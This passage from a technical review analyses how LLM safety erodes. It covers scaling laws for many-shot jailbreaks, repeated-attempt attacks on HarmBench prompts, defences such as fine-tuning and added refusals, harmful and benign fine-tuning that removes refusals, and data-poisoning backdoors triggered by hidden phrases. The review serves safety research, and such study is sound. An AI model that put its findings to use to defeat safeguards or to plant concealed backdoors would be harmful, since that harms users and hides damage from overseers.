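The probability hardly changes over the first four shots, then climbs steeply and levels off, which gives the S-shape seen in harmful response rates. However, the NLL does not follow a power law, because towards the end it decays exponentially. Every two shots divide its height above the floor by about nine.

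The published formula multiplies n by a fitted "efficiency coefficient". One example may contain many tokens, and some examples carry more information than others, so an example can count as more or less than one unit of evidence. The coefficient stretches or compresses the horizontal axis but leaves the decay exponential. The derivation also treats all the examples in a prompt as identical, although real examples differ.

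To check whether the fitted constants had their intended meaning, the paper used small models trained from scratch on artificial text. Five random generators each produced a fifth of the text, so the correct prior weights were known to be equal. The fitted weights were noisy but roughly equal. The efficiency coefficient generally rose with the length of the examples, as it should if longer examples carry more evidence.

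This last result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a prompt's length mattered more than its number of examples. But the Bayesian account would need another cause to explain why meaningless text also weakened resistance, since such text is not evidence for any task.

Even a good match would not show that a model performs Bayesian inference. The paper makes no such claim, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted its data about as well.

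### Evidence that counts for less and less

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* starts from the same two-task calculation and changes how fast the evidence accumulates. In its formula, the log odds after n shots are

log odds = log prior odds + γ · n^(1−α)

where γ sets the strength of the evidence. If α is 0, every shot counts equally, and the formula reduces to the one above. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of n, so four times as many shots provide only twice as much evidence.

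The discount greatly changes how many shots it takes for the two tasks to become equally likely. With the prior and the evidence from the table above, it takes 6.3 shots if α is 0 and about 40 if α is 0.5. In general, the number of shots is the initial log odds against compliance divided by γ, all raised to the power 1/(1 − α).

This account assumes the power law. Its derivation starts from earlier measurements, including those by Anil and colleagues, in which the NLL of the nth example falls as n^(−α). The sum of n such terms grows approximately as n^(1−α), and the formula uses this sum as the evidence. The account can therefore explain why a smooth NLL curve goes with a sudden change in behaviour, but not why the NLL follows a power law.

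The formula also doesn't reproduce the power law it was built from. Once compliance is the more likely task, the NLL of a compliant answer shrinks roughly as e^(−γ · n^(1−α)), which eventually falls faster than any power law. With α at 0.5, as in the example, going from 100 to 400 shots would cut the NLL from 0.017 to 0.0000003, whereas a power law with the same exponent would only halve it. The formula is therefore better suited to locating the change in behaviour than to describing the NLL at high shot counts.

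The steering experiments support the division into a prior and evidence. Steering a model's activations towards a trait should add a constant to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains, just as a different prior would. With moderate steering, the curves shifted in this way. With very strong steering, they no longer did, and the models' yes-or-no answers moved towards 50%.

### From two tasks to a continuum

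A Bayesian learner can produce a power law if its list of possible tasks has no gaps. Suppose that, instead of "comply" and "refuse", the learner considers every compliance rate between 0 and 1, all equally likely beforehand. A rate r gives a run of n compliant examples with probability r^n, and the average of r^n over all rates is 1/(n + 1). The probability that the next example is also compliant is the chance of n + 1 in a row divided by the chance of n in a row:

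P(next) = [1/(n + 2)] / [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After 98 compliant examples, the predicted probability that the next response complies is 99%. For large n, its NLL is close to 1/n, which is a power law with an exponent of 1 and no floor. The decay is slower than the exponential decay for two separate tasks, where the examples soon rule one task out, because on a continuum of compliance rates there are always some slightly below 1 that the examples have not yet ruled out.

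*Predictability, complexity and learning*, by Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, gives a more general result that also allows smaller exponents. As a sequence gets longer, the amount of information its past gives about its future can stay finite, grow as a logarithm or grow as a power law. It grows as a logarithm when the rule behind the sequence has a fixed number of unknown constants, such as the single compliance rate above. It can grow as a power law when no fixed number of constants is enough to describe the rule, for example when the rule is an unknown smooth curve.

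For an ideal learner, the growth rate of this quantity is the extra NLL on the next example from not yet knowing the rule. If the quantity grows as log n, its growth rate is proportional to 1/n, which again gives an exponent of 1. If it grows as √n, the rate is proportional to 1/√n, which gives an exponent of 0.5. Flat many-shot curves could therefore arise if shots gradually specify something open-ended, such as a style of answering. This explanation extends a theorem about ideal learners, and we don't yet know whether a language model's range of possible tasks has the right structure for it to apply.

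### Averages over easy and hard prompts

Averaging exponentials can produce a power law without any learning. In the clearest case, a tester makes k independent attempts at the same request and counts a success if at least one gets a harmful answer. The model retains nothing from one attempt to the next.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But when testers averaged the success rate over a set of prompts, its negative logarithm fell as a power law in k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

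One case has an exact solution. Let the prompts' success chances be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average probability of holding out is then the area under the curve (1 − p)^k from p = 0 to p = 1, which is

average survival = 1/(k + 1)

The table compares this average with three individual prompts.

| Attempts (k) | Survival, p = 50% | Survival, p = 1% | Survival, p = 0.1% | Average survival |
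|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 91% | 99% | 10% |
| 99 | almost 0 | 37% | 91% | 1% |
| 999 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 0.1% |

The chance that a prompt has not yet succeeded falls exponentially with the number of attempts, at a rate that differs between prompts. Easy prompts dominate the average at first, but most of them soon succeed. After k attempts, the prompts that have not succeeded are mostly those with a success chance below about 1/k per attempt. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one prompt in k is that hard, so the average falls as 1/k.

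The same reasoning gives other exponents. Suppose that the share of prompts with a success chance below s is proportional to s^b when s is small. The share of prompts that have not yet succeeded after k attempts is then roughly proportional to (1/k)^b, which is a power law with exponent b. If b is 0.5, there are many very hard prompts, and a hundredfold increase in attempts lowers that share only tenfold. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that such a distribution is sufficient for a power law at large k and, under mild conditions, necessary. The exponent therefore depends only on how many very hard prompts there are. At large k, the share that has not yet succeeded is small, so the negative logarithm of the average success rate is almost equal to it and follows the same power law.

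They checked this against data from several frontier models on 159 HarmBench prompts, and from the Pythia family of open models on 128 mathematics problems. The curves for individual prompts and problems fell exponentially, as expected if attempts are independent. Where the average followed a power law, the distribution of success chances had the excess of hard cases needed to produce one. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard prompts, and its average fell faster than any power law.

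It is less clear why difficulty should have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build benchmarks deliberately include a range of difficulty, and that researchers take more interest in results that show a power law. If so, the exponent depends on the benchmark as well as the model.

### A drifting exponent and a final exponential

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that repeated attempts do not follow a power law with a fixed exponent, even on average. It adapts a "trap model" from the physics of glasses, in which a system escapes a trap when random motion carries it over a barrier. Each prompt has an effective barrier of height E, and an attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). Across prompts, the heights roughly follow a bell curve.

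Under this assumption, extremely hard prompts are rarer than a power law requires. Average survival still falls much more slowly than survival for a single prompt, but the exponent keeps rising, eventually in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts. Biroli measured survival with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 prompts. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and never levelled off. Over a short range of attempts, a rising exponent like this is easy to mistake for a constant one.

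A separate departure comes from the size of the prompt set. An average over a finite set is a sum of finitely many exponentials, and the slowest of them eventually outlasts the rest. For P prompts, of which the hardest has a success chance of p_min, the average survival ends up as

(1 − p_min)^k / P

which is a pure exponential. The evenly spread example shows how large the effect can be. Replace the continuous spread with 100 prompts whose success chances are 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%. After nine attempts, average survival is 9.5%, close to the 10% of the continuous case. After 99 attempts it is 0.58% instead of 1%, and after 999 it is about 2,300 times lower than the power law predicts.

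Biroli found the same break in the measurements. Once even the hardest prompt had probably succeeded, the exponent rose from about 2 to about 100. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) had reported a switch from a power law to an exponential in data of this kind. Biroli attributes the switch to the limited number of prompts and tested this by drawing random subsets of them. Each subset followed the common curve until its own hardest prompt dominated, and larger subsets followed it for longer. This is good evidence that the break Biroli observed came from the test set rather than from a change in how the model responded.

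The position of the break also depends on the grader. For one Qwen model with 3 billion weights, the break came at around 100 attempts with a lenient grader. With a stricter grader, it was estimated from the fitted curve to be at around 20,000 attempts, beyond the range of the experiment. People who checked samples of the flagged answers judged 14% of those flagged by the lenient grader to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter one. The curves had a similar general shape under both graders but different fitted constants.

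Schaeffer et al. and Biroli disagree about the distribution of difficulty, and they tested mostly different models and prompts. They agree that survival falls exponentially on each prompt and that variation between prompts makes the average fall more slowly.

### Could averaging shape the many-shot curves?

The argument does not automatically apply to many-shot prompting. When attempts at a prompt are independent, the probability that all of them fail must decay exponentially with their number. Shots in a single prompt are not independent attempts, because the model reads them together, and no theorem determines how the NLL of an answer must fall as shots are added. The averaging also differs, since Schaeffer and colleagues took the logarithm of an average success rate, while Anil and colleagues averaged the logarithms.

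Even so, the same mathematics would apply if each question's NLL fell exponentially at its own rate, as the two-task Bayesian formula predicts once compliance is the more likely task. Suppose the height of each question's NLL above its floor falls as e^(−rn), where n is the number of shots and r is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The average height is then (1 − e^(−n))/n, which is almost exactly 1/n after the first few shots. So a Bayesian learner with only two tasks per question could produce a power law on average, with an exponent that depends on how many questions have a very small r.

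Several results are compatible with this combination. Claude 2.0 took more shots to comply with requests about violence than with requests about deception, so questions differ in how many shots they need. Changing the speaker labels moved the starting level but left the exponent roughly the same, which would follow if the labels altered the prior weights but not the evidence in each shot. The belief-dynamics formula also fits averages of a model's behaviour better than it fits the raw data, so the curves for individual questions may well be less regular than the published ones.

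Other results fit the mixture explanation less well. The exponents were similar across the four categories of malicious request. If the mixture of questions determines the exponent, all four categories must happen to contain similar mixtures, whereas a common mechanism inside the model would explain the similarity directly. Very flat curves are also hard to explain with a mixture alone. An exponent of 0.08 with no floor would require more than half of the questions to have a rate r below a thousandth of the fastest, and halving the NLL of those questions would take hundreds of shots or more. A high floor is a more plausible cause of curves that flat.

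Data on single questions could distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter would keep one final question and answer fixed, measure the NLL at each number of shots, and repeat this with many random selections of shots. Averaging only over the selections would give one curve per question.

If averaging over questions produces the power law, the curves for individual questions should fall exponentially, or drop suddenly at different points, and only their average should be straight on a log-log plot. The distribution of rates across questions should then predict the exponent of the average, as it does for repeated attempts. If each question's curve is itself a power law with a similar exponent, the cause must be in how the model processes the shots.

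The same data would test the toy attention model, whose 1/n term appears only after averaging over selections of shots. In a single prompt, the slope term does not cancel, and it shrinks only as 1/√n. In the earlier example with 100 shots, the average probability is 0.003 below its limit, but individual prompts typically differ from the average by about 0.01. Different selections of shots should therefore give noticeably different results for the same question, and quadrupling the number of shots should halve that spread.

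## Does more safety training slow the erosion or only delay it?

Safety training could protect a model from long prompts by changing any of the three constants in the power law. A higher starting level C only delays failure, a smaller exponent α slows the erosion, and a high enough floor K prevents failure.

Every kind of safety training that Anil and colleagues tried on models in the Claude 2.0 family raised C and left α about the same. In 2025, Ackerman and Panickssery flattened the curve in a small model, but they tested it only on prompts about as long as those it was trained on.

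### Training that raised the starting level

Anil and colleagues first measured the NLL of harmful answers at several points during ordinary post-training. They tested insults during supervised fine-tuning, and both insults and deception during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the lines on the log-log plot moved up but kept roughly the same slope, and the floor K did not shift much.

Reinforcement learning may have raised C partly by making the model more confident in whatever it already preferred, which raises the NLL of every unlikely answer, harmful or not. Lowering the softmax temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, has a similar effect, so if overconfidence explained the rise, a higher temperature should undo it. Anil and colleagues recalculated Claude 2.0's NLLs for insults at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. The best, 1.3, lowered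 the curve only slightly compared with the rise during reinforcement learning, so overconfidence was not the main cause.

They then trained the model on many-shot prompts. For the supervised version, they wrote prompts with up to ten shots that mixed harmful and harmless questions and answers in every combination and always ended with a harmless answer. They tested the model with up to 30 shots. Training made harmful answers less likely, but each added harmful shot still lowered the NLL of those answers about as fast as before.

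The reinforcement learning version used a smaller Claude 2.0 model. Many-shot prompts of up to ten shots replaced the usual harmful requests, and a second model scored the answers and penalised harmful ones. Again, C rose and α stayed the same. Devoting up to half of the training prompts to many-shot attacks made no qualitative difference.

Examples of harmless answers, by contrast, lost almost all their effect after enough supervised training. Before the training, adding them to a prompt made further harmless answers more likely, as in-context learning would predict. By the end of training, the model had already learned to give such answers, so the examples had little left to teach it. Training against harmful answers makes those answers less likely at the start, so examples of them have more room to raise that likelihood.

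### What a higher starting level buys

How much protection a higher C gives depends on the shape of the curve. Under a power law with no floor, the NLL falls to a chosen level L when the number of shots reaches

n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 2 if α is 1, 4 if α is 0.5, and 1,024 if α is 0.1. When α is small and the curve is flat, a modest amount of safety training could put the failure far beyond any context window. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough for a product with a limited window. They also warn that an attacker can shorten the required prompt by combining the shots with another jailbreak that lowers C. Halving C divides the number of shots by 2^(1/α).

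Under the two-task Bayesian law, more safety training delays the erosion much less, because every shot adds a fixed amount to the log odds of compliance. Cutting the prior tenfold subtracts 2.3 from the log odds. If each shot adds 0.22, about ten more shots make up the difference, whether the model needed 20 shots before the training or 200. Cutting the prior a thousandfold adds only about 31 shots.

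*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* gives a formula in which the number of shots needed for even odds of compliance (the crossover point) grows as the initial log odds against compliance to the power 1/(1−α). This formula has been tested the most directly. When the experimenters shifted a model's prior by steering its activations, the predicted crossover points correlated closely with the measured ones (0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B). But the test used steering rather than safety training, which may change more than the prior.

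The table compares the formulas for a model that reaches a given level of compliance at 64 shots. Its harmful answer starts with an NLL of 8, or a probability of 0.03%, and safety training then cuts that probability by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. For the Bayesian law, the cuts apply to the prior.

| Curve | Before | One tenfold cut | Two cuts | Three cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-task Bayesian law, 0.22 per shot | 64 | 74 | 85 | 95 |
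| Belief-dynamics formula, α = 0.1 | 64 | 85 | 106 | 128 |
| Power law, α = 0.5, K = 0 | 64 | 106 | 159 | 222 |
| Power law, α = 0.1, K = 0 | 64 | 800 | 6,000 | 32,000 |

If the context window holds 1,000 shots, two tenfold cuts are more than enough under the flat power law, but about 90 would be needed under the Bayesian law. A developer who picked the wrong curve could badly overestimate the value of the training. Goodness of fit doesn't help much in choosing between curves, because several formulas fit the existing data about equally well.

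In the power law, a small α helps the defender because each shot achieves little, so the attacker needs many more shots to make up for added safety training. But in the belief-dynamics formula, a small α lets the attacker catch up quickly, because later shots count for nearly as much as early ones. The two formulas give the same figures when α is 0.5.

The factor of 1,024 also depends on the curve having no floor. Flat curves come mostly from full-length answers, whose high floors can make a true exponent of 1 look like 0.1. If the true exponent is 1, doubling the height above the floor only doubles the number of shots needed, and using the apparent exponent would overstate the benefit by a factor of about 500.

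Raising the floor is the surest protection. Suppose an attack becomes a concern when the NLL falls to 3, which is a probability of 5%. With C at 8, α at 0.5 and no floor, the NLL falls to 3 after about seven shots. With a floor of 2 it takes 64 shots, and with a floor of 3 the NLL never reaches 3.

### Does training remove the behaviour or make it a less likely guess?

Under the Bayesian law, safety training could change the model in two ways. It might lower the prior weight on the harmful task, so that more examples are needed to shift the model towards complying. Or it might lower the probability the model gives to the right continuation when all the weight is on that task. The second change would raise the floor. If that probability fell from 90% to 5%, the floor would rise from 0.1 to 3, and no number of examples would fully restore the behaviour.

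*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* tests this on the small models trained on artificial text from five random generators. The researchers trained each model further to favour the first generator, then tried to bring back the other four with examples in the prompt. In the supervised version, they fine-tuned on text from the favoured generator alone, using between 1% and 100% of the amount a model would read in five passes through its pretraining data.

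Light training mainly changed the prior. Past a certain amount of training, nearly all the prior weight moved abruptly to the favoured generator, and larger models needed more training to reach that point. Heavier training also weakened what the models had learned about the other four generators, so examples could no longer fully restore the old behaviour.

The experimenters also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO altered the models' knowledge more than supervised training did, and it also damaged their knowledge of the favoured generator. It changed the shape of the learning curves too. The typical error of all four fitted formulas, including the power law, was about 3% before further training, 7% after supervised training and more than 8% after DPO. A developer who trains a model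 heavily may therefore find that the old formula fits poorly even with new constants.

The same study also tested a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training (the Base and Instruct versions), on three undesirable personality traits and harmful requests from HarmBench. The fitted prior for the harmful behaviours was lower in the Instruct version, but with enough examples in the prompt, the weight on the harmful task approached 100% in both. One possible reason post-training didn't prevent this is that developers use far less computation for it than for pretraining, so real safety training may resemble the artificial experiments with the least safety training.

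This agrees with the finding that training raises C without changing α, since a lower prior also shifts the curve without changing how quickly examples take effect. However, the interpretation in terms of priors depends on the formula being accurate, and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

### Training that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which an assistant insulted the user or answered harmful requests, followed by a polite final reply or a refusal. These prompts contained 8 to 49 shots for harmful requests and up to 65 for insults. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which they included to preserve the model's general abilities.

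The researchers combined the fine-tuning with a change to the input. Chat models use special markers to show who is speaking, and a company that hosts a model can strip these markers from user input. An attacker then has to invent speaker labels to imitate a conversation. Half of the many-shot training prompts used such labels, so the model also learned to resist the imitation.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the two judging models rated inappropriate at the largest number of shots, or a range where their results differed.

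| Test set | Original model | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

Stripping the markers alone stopped the attack on all three sets of harmful requests, but insults remained common until the model was also fine-tuned. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that stripping worked so well partly because a model this small struggles to follow a conversation with unfamiliar labels. Larger models may follow one more easily, as Claude 2.0 did.

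When the prompts used invented labels, fine-tuning changed the slopes of the NLL curves but hardly changed their fitted starting levels, which is nearly the reverse of what Anil and colleagues found. The slope for insults on the log-log plot went from −0.013 to +0.005, so added shots made an insult slightly less likely. The slopes for sets 2 and 3 also went from negative to slightly positive, although neither set had appeared in the training data. Set 1 had supplied training examples, but its curve still fell, at about 60% of its former slope.

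The training that flattened the curves did not harm ordinary in-context learning. When Ackerman and Panickssery gave the models up to 64 examples of digits labelled odd or even, with no instructions, the fine-tuned model learned the task as well as the original. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, was close to the original's (7.73 against 7.85), and it refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in style, as the judging models chose the original's replies in long ordinary conversations by more than two to one. Anil and colleagues had worried that it would be hard to suppress many-shot attacks without also suppressing useful in-context learning, because both might rely on the same mechanism, but in this model, at least, training could do it.

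Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between the two studies to the invented labels. They report that without those examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. The range of shots may also matter. The earlier supervised experiment trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30, so it measured whether resistance carried over to longer prompts. The later one tested on up to 48 shots, which was within its training range. A model could learn to ignore shots in prompts of the lengths it trained on but still follow them in longer prompts.

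These experiments could not settle the matter because Llama 3.1 8B's context window was limited to 8,192 tokens. Ackerman and Panickssery extended the fitted line for set 1 and estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. On that set, even the improved training may only have slowed the decline and greatly delayed failure. They point out that a developer could also train on longer attacks, but nobody has shown how far beyond the training range the slope would stay flat.

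### Defences that change the prompt

A developer can also add text to the user's prompt without changing the weights. Anil and colleagues tried two versions of this on Claude 2.0 with 256 harmful questions. Placing 20 examples of refusals before a 205-shot attack cut its success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing a short warning before and after the attack cut the rate to 2%, and the warning also worked on shorter prompts. They did not measure whether the warning made the model less helpful with harmless requests.

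The position of the added text probably explains much of that gap. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* places the same refusal at different points in a 32-shot attack on Llama 3.1 8B. The attack succeeded 58% of the time with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end, after the harmful question.

With the refusal at the end, longer attacks did no better. Between 32 and 256 shots, the success rate stayed at or below about 4% for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and below 3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Without the defence, the highest rates over that range were 63.5% for Llama, 39.5% for Qwen, 10.7% for Gemini and 12.1% for DeepSeek. The side effects were small, with Llama's refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark rising from 9.0% to 9.2%. Fine-tuning the model on attacks spread over several turns instead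 raised those refusals to 28%, and a quarter of the 32-shot attacks still succeeded.

The study explains the defence as a correction to the model's internal representation of the harmful question. On this account, harmful shots gradually move that representation towards the region that harmless questions occupy, and the added refusal moves it back. This cannot be quite right for models that read from left to right, because text that comes after a question cannot change how the model processed it. The refusal must act later, on the activations from which the model produces its answer.

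A higher floor, a smaller exponent, or a starting level high enough to move the failure past 256 shots would each keep success rates low up to that point. Success rates alone can't show which of these constants changed, and the study reports no NLLs that could. The same is true of the tests of the warning text.

Reasoning models can be defended by letting them reason for longer, without extra text or training. Zaremba and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic and mathematics problems along with many examples of a wrong answer that an attacker wanted. Longer attacks succeeded more often when the amount of reasoning was fixed, but the success rate for an attack of any given length tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. More reasoning therefore delays the erosion, and the developer has to supply the extra computation for every answer.

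More reasoning did not reliably lower the success rate of many-shot attacks that made harmful requests. These attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, or up to 25% when the requests were in the past tense. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since people often disagree about whether a borderline answer breaks the rules, whereas a sum is either right or wrong. They did not fit a power law. This would be harder for a reasoning model, because the probability of a prewritten answer depends on the reasoning before it, which varies between attempts.

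## How few fine-tuning examples weaken safety training, and does their content matter?

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but the number of examples is a poor measure of how much training the model received. In another test on the same model, the effect of ten examples ranged from slight to nearly total, depending on how many times the model trained on them. The content of the examples matters at least as much. In a 2026 experiment, a model answered 71% of harmful requests after training on one set of 1,000 harmless examples, but under 3% after training on a different 1,000 from the same collection.

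### The first ten examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, making five passes over each set. They then tested the models on 330 new harmful requests. The table gives the harmful response rates.

| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
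| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the rate by 87 percentage points, compared with 90 points for 100 examples. For Llama 2, ten examples raised the rate by about 50 points and 100 examples raised it by 80, with no increase between 50 and 100 examples.

The effect is clearly large, but these figures barely constrain the shape of the curve. With 330 requests, a rate near 90% has a margin of error of three to four percentage points, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's three results are about the same. Those results would roughly fit either a curve that reaches 80% after five examples or one that stays near 2% for the first five and then jumps at around eight. Llama 2's results include only one point between the start and the plateau. Tests with one, two and five examples would help to tell such curves apart, as would measuring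 the NLL of harmful answers.

### What counts as a dose

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in gradient steps, each based on a batch of examples, and the learning rate sets how far each step moves them. The number of steps is

steps = examples × passes / batch size

Qi and colleagues used batches of ten for Llama 2, so the run with ten examples took only five steps. The run with 50 examples took 25 steps, and the run with 100 took 50 steps. The rise from 50% to 80% could therefore come from more varied examples or from five times as many steps.

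In another experiment, they kept the examples the same and varied the number of training passes. They wrote ten conversations, none openly harmful, to train the model to adopt an obedient persona. They then tested the model with the same persona. Before the training, the persona alone produced no harmful answers.

| Passes over the same ten examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 54.2% |
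| 5 | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 68.2% |

Additional passes over the same fine-tuning examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate from 7% to 87%. But with 100 openly harmful examples, the number of passes made little difference, probably because the rate was already near its maximum.

A lower learning rate also raises the number of examples needed, but much less than proportionally. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker slips examples into a dataset that someone else will use for training. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 questions and answers, some of which taught it to switch to German after a trigger phrase. At the highest learning rate, 20 poisoned examples made the model switch more than 80% of the time. At a rate 16 times lower,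 it took 90. It would have taken 320 if only the product of training steps and learning rate mattered.

### Number or share of the dataset?

A company that offers fine-tuning may receive datasets in which a few harmful examples are mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of harmful examples or their share of the dataset matters in such a mixture.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger phrase, a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. Each dataset contained ordinary examples, plus equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with harmful answers, and harmful requests without it, paired with refusals. They trained the model for one pass over the data.

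For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 ordinary examples as with 1,000. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the language-switching version, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of a 1,000-example dataset but 0.09% of a 100,000-example one. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results, which implies that 80% success would take about 30 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset and about 34 in the larger. The formula is not a power law in the number of poisoned examples, and they warn that other formulas could fit the same range.

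Pretraining gave a similar result. In models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant only when they are scattered through the dataset. When they all came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on ordinary data weakened the backdoor and had almost removed it after 100,000 examples. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough to implant the backdoor but 20 were not.

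A backdoor is also unusually easy to preserve, because ordinary examples do not contain the trigger and so do not contradict it. When the harmful examples have no trigger, refusals in the dataset directly contradict them, so the mixture matters much more. Qi and colleagues kept 100 harmful examples in the dataset and added harmful requests paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate fell from 91.8% with no refusals to 72.1% with 10, 26.4% with 50 and 23.0% with 100.

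After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples with a trigger added, plus 100 refusals without it, the model gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger but only 4.2% of those without. A developer who did not know the trigger would have seen little sign of the damage.

### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues measured the damage from harmless data by training GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful response rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly. Llama 2's rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the damage, but extra passes did not reliably do so. Tens of thousands of ordinary examples did less harm than ten harmful ones, which is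 hard to reconcile with any law that depends only on the number of examples.

Some ordinary examples do much more damage than others. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed any openly harmful entries from the data, ranked the rest by how much each would change the model's weights, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the top 100 outliers. The table gives the average harmfulness, from 1 to 5, of the model's answers to Qi and colleagues' 330 requests.

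| Training data | Dolly | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.21 | 1.13 |
| The full dataset | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| 100 selected outliers | 3.71 | 3.47 |

The model scored 1.18 without fine-tuning, so 100 random examples had almost no effect. The outliers did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful examples, which raised the score to 3.55 in the same study. But that comparison depends on the training recipe, since Qi and colleagues got a score of 4.54 from the same model with their own 100 harmful examples.

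Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined as Guan and colleagues added more. They suggest that the later examples diluted the damaging ones. Because they added the highest-ranked examples first, each increase in number also lowered the average risk, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores every example in a dataset instead of picking out the extremes. It identifies a "danger direction", the overall change in a model's weights after fine-tuning on openly harmful data, and a "safety direction", the change after extra safety training. An example's risk score measures how much further one training step on that example would move the weights in the danger direction than in the safety direction.

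The researchers ranked Dolly's examples by this score and drew five sets of 1,000, from the highest risk to the lowest. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each set. The number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate were also the same, so only the content differed. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model answered harmfully.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
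|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The scores carry over between models. Those computed on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model also correctly ranked the five sets for a version four times as large, whose rates ran from 28.9% down to 2.0%. Scores from Qwen also worked on Llama, and vice versa. Much of the risk therefore seems to lie in the examples rather than in one model's peculiarities.

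Guan and colleagues' ranking did poorly in the same test. After fine-tuning on the Dolly examples it ranked as riskiest, Llama 2 gave harmful answers only 3.5% of the time. The two studies used different training methods and graders, and the test used sets of 1,000 examples, ten times as many as Guan and colleagues used. Their method may find a small number of very damaging examples but be of little use for ranking the rest of the dataset.

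The risk-scoring study also tracked the weights during training and found that safety declined unevenly. As Qwen3 8B trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its weights first moved quickly in the danger direction, while its score on an automated safety measure fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score fell to below 1. Llama 2 showed a similar pattern, as did Llama 3.1 on Dolly, but Llama 3.1's score declined more evenly on Alpaca.

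When the number of Alpaca examples increased from 3,000 to 50,000, the weights' final movement in the danger direction grew by only half, from about 8 to 12, but the final safety score fell from 3.8 to −0.3. A model can thus be close to a collapse in safety while its answers still look mostly safe, and a modest further change in its weights may be enough to cause it.

### When a narrow fault spreads

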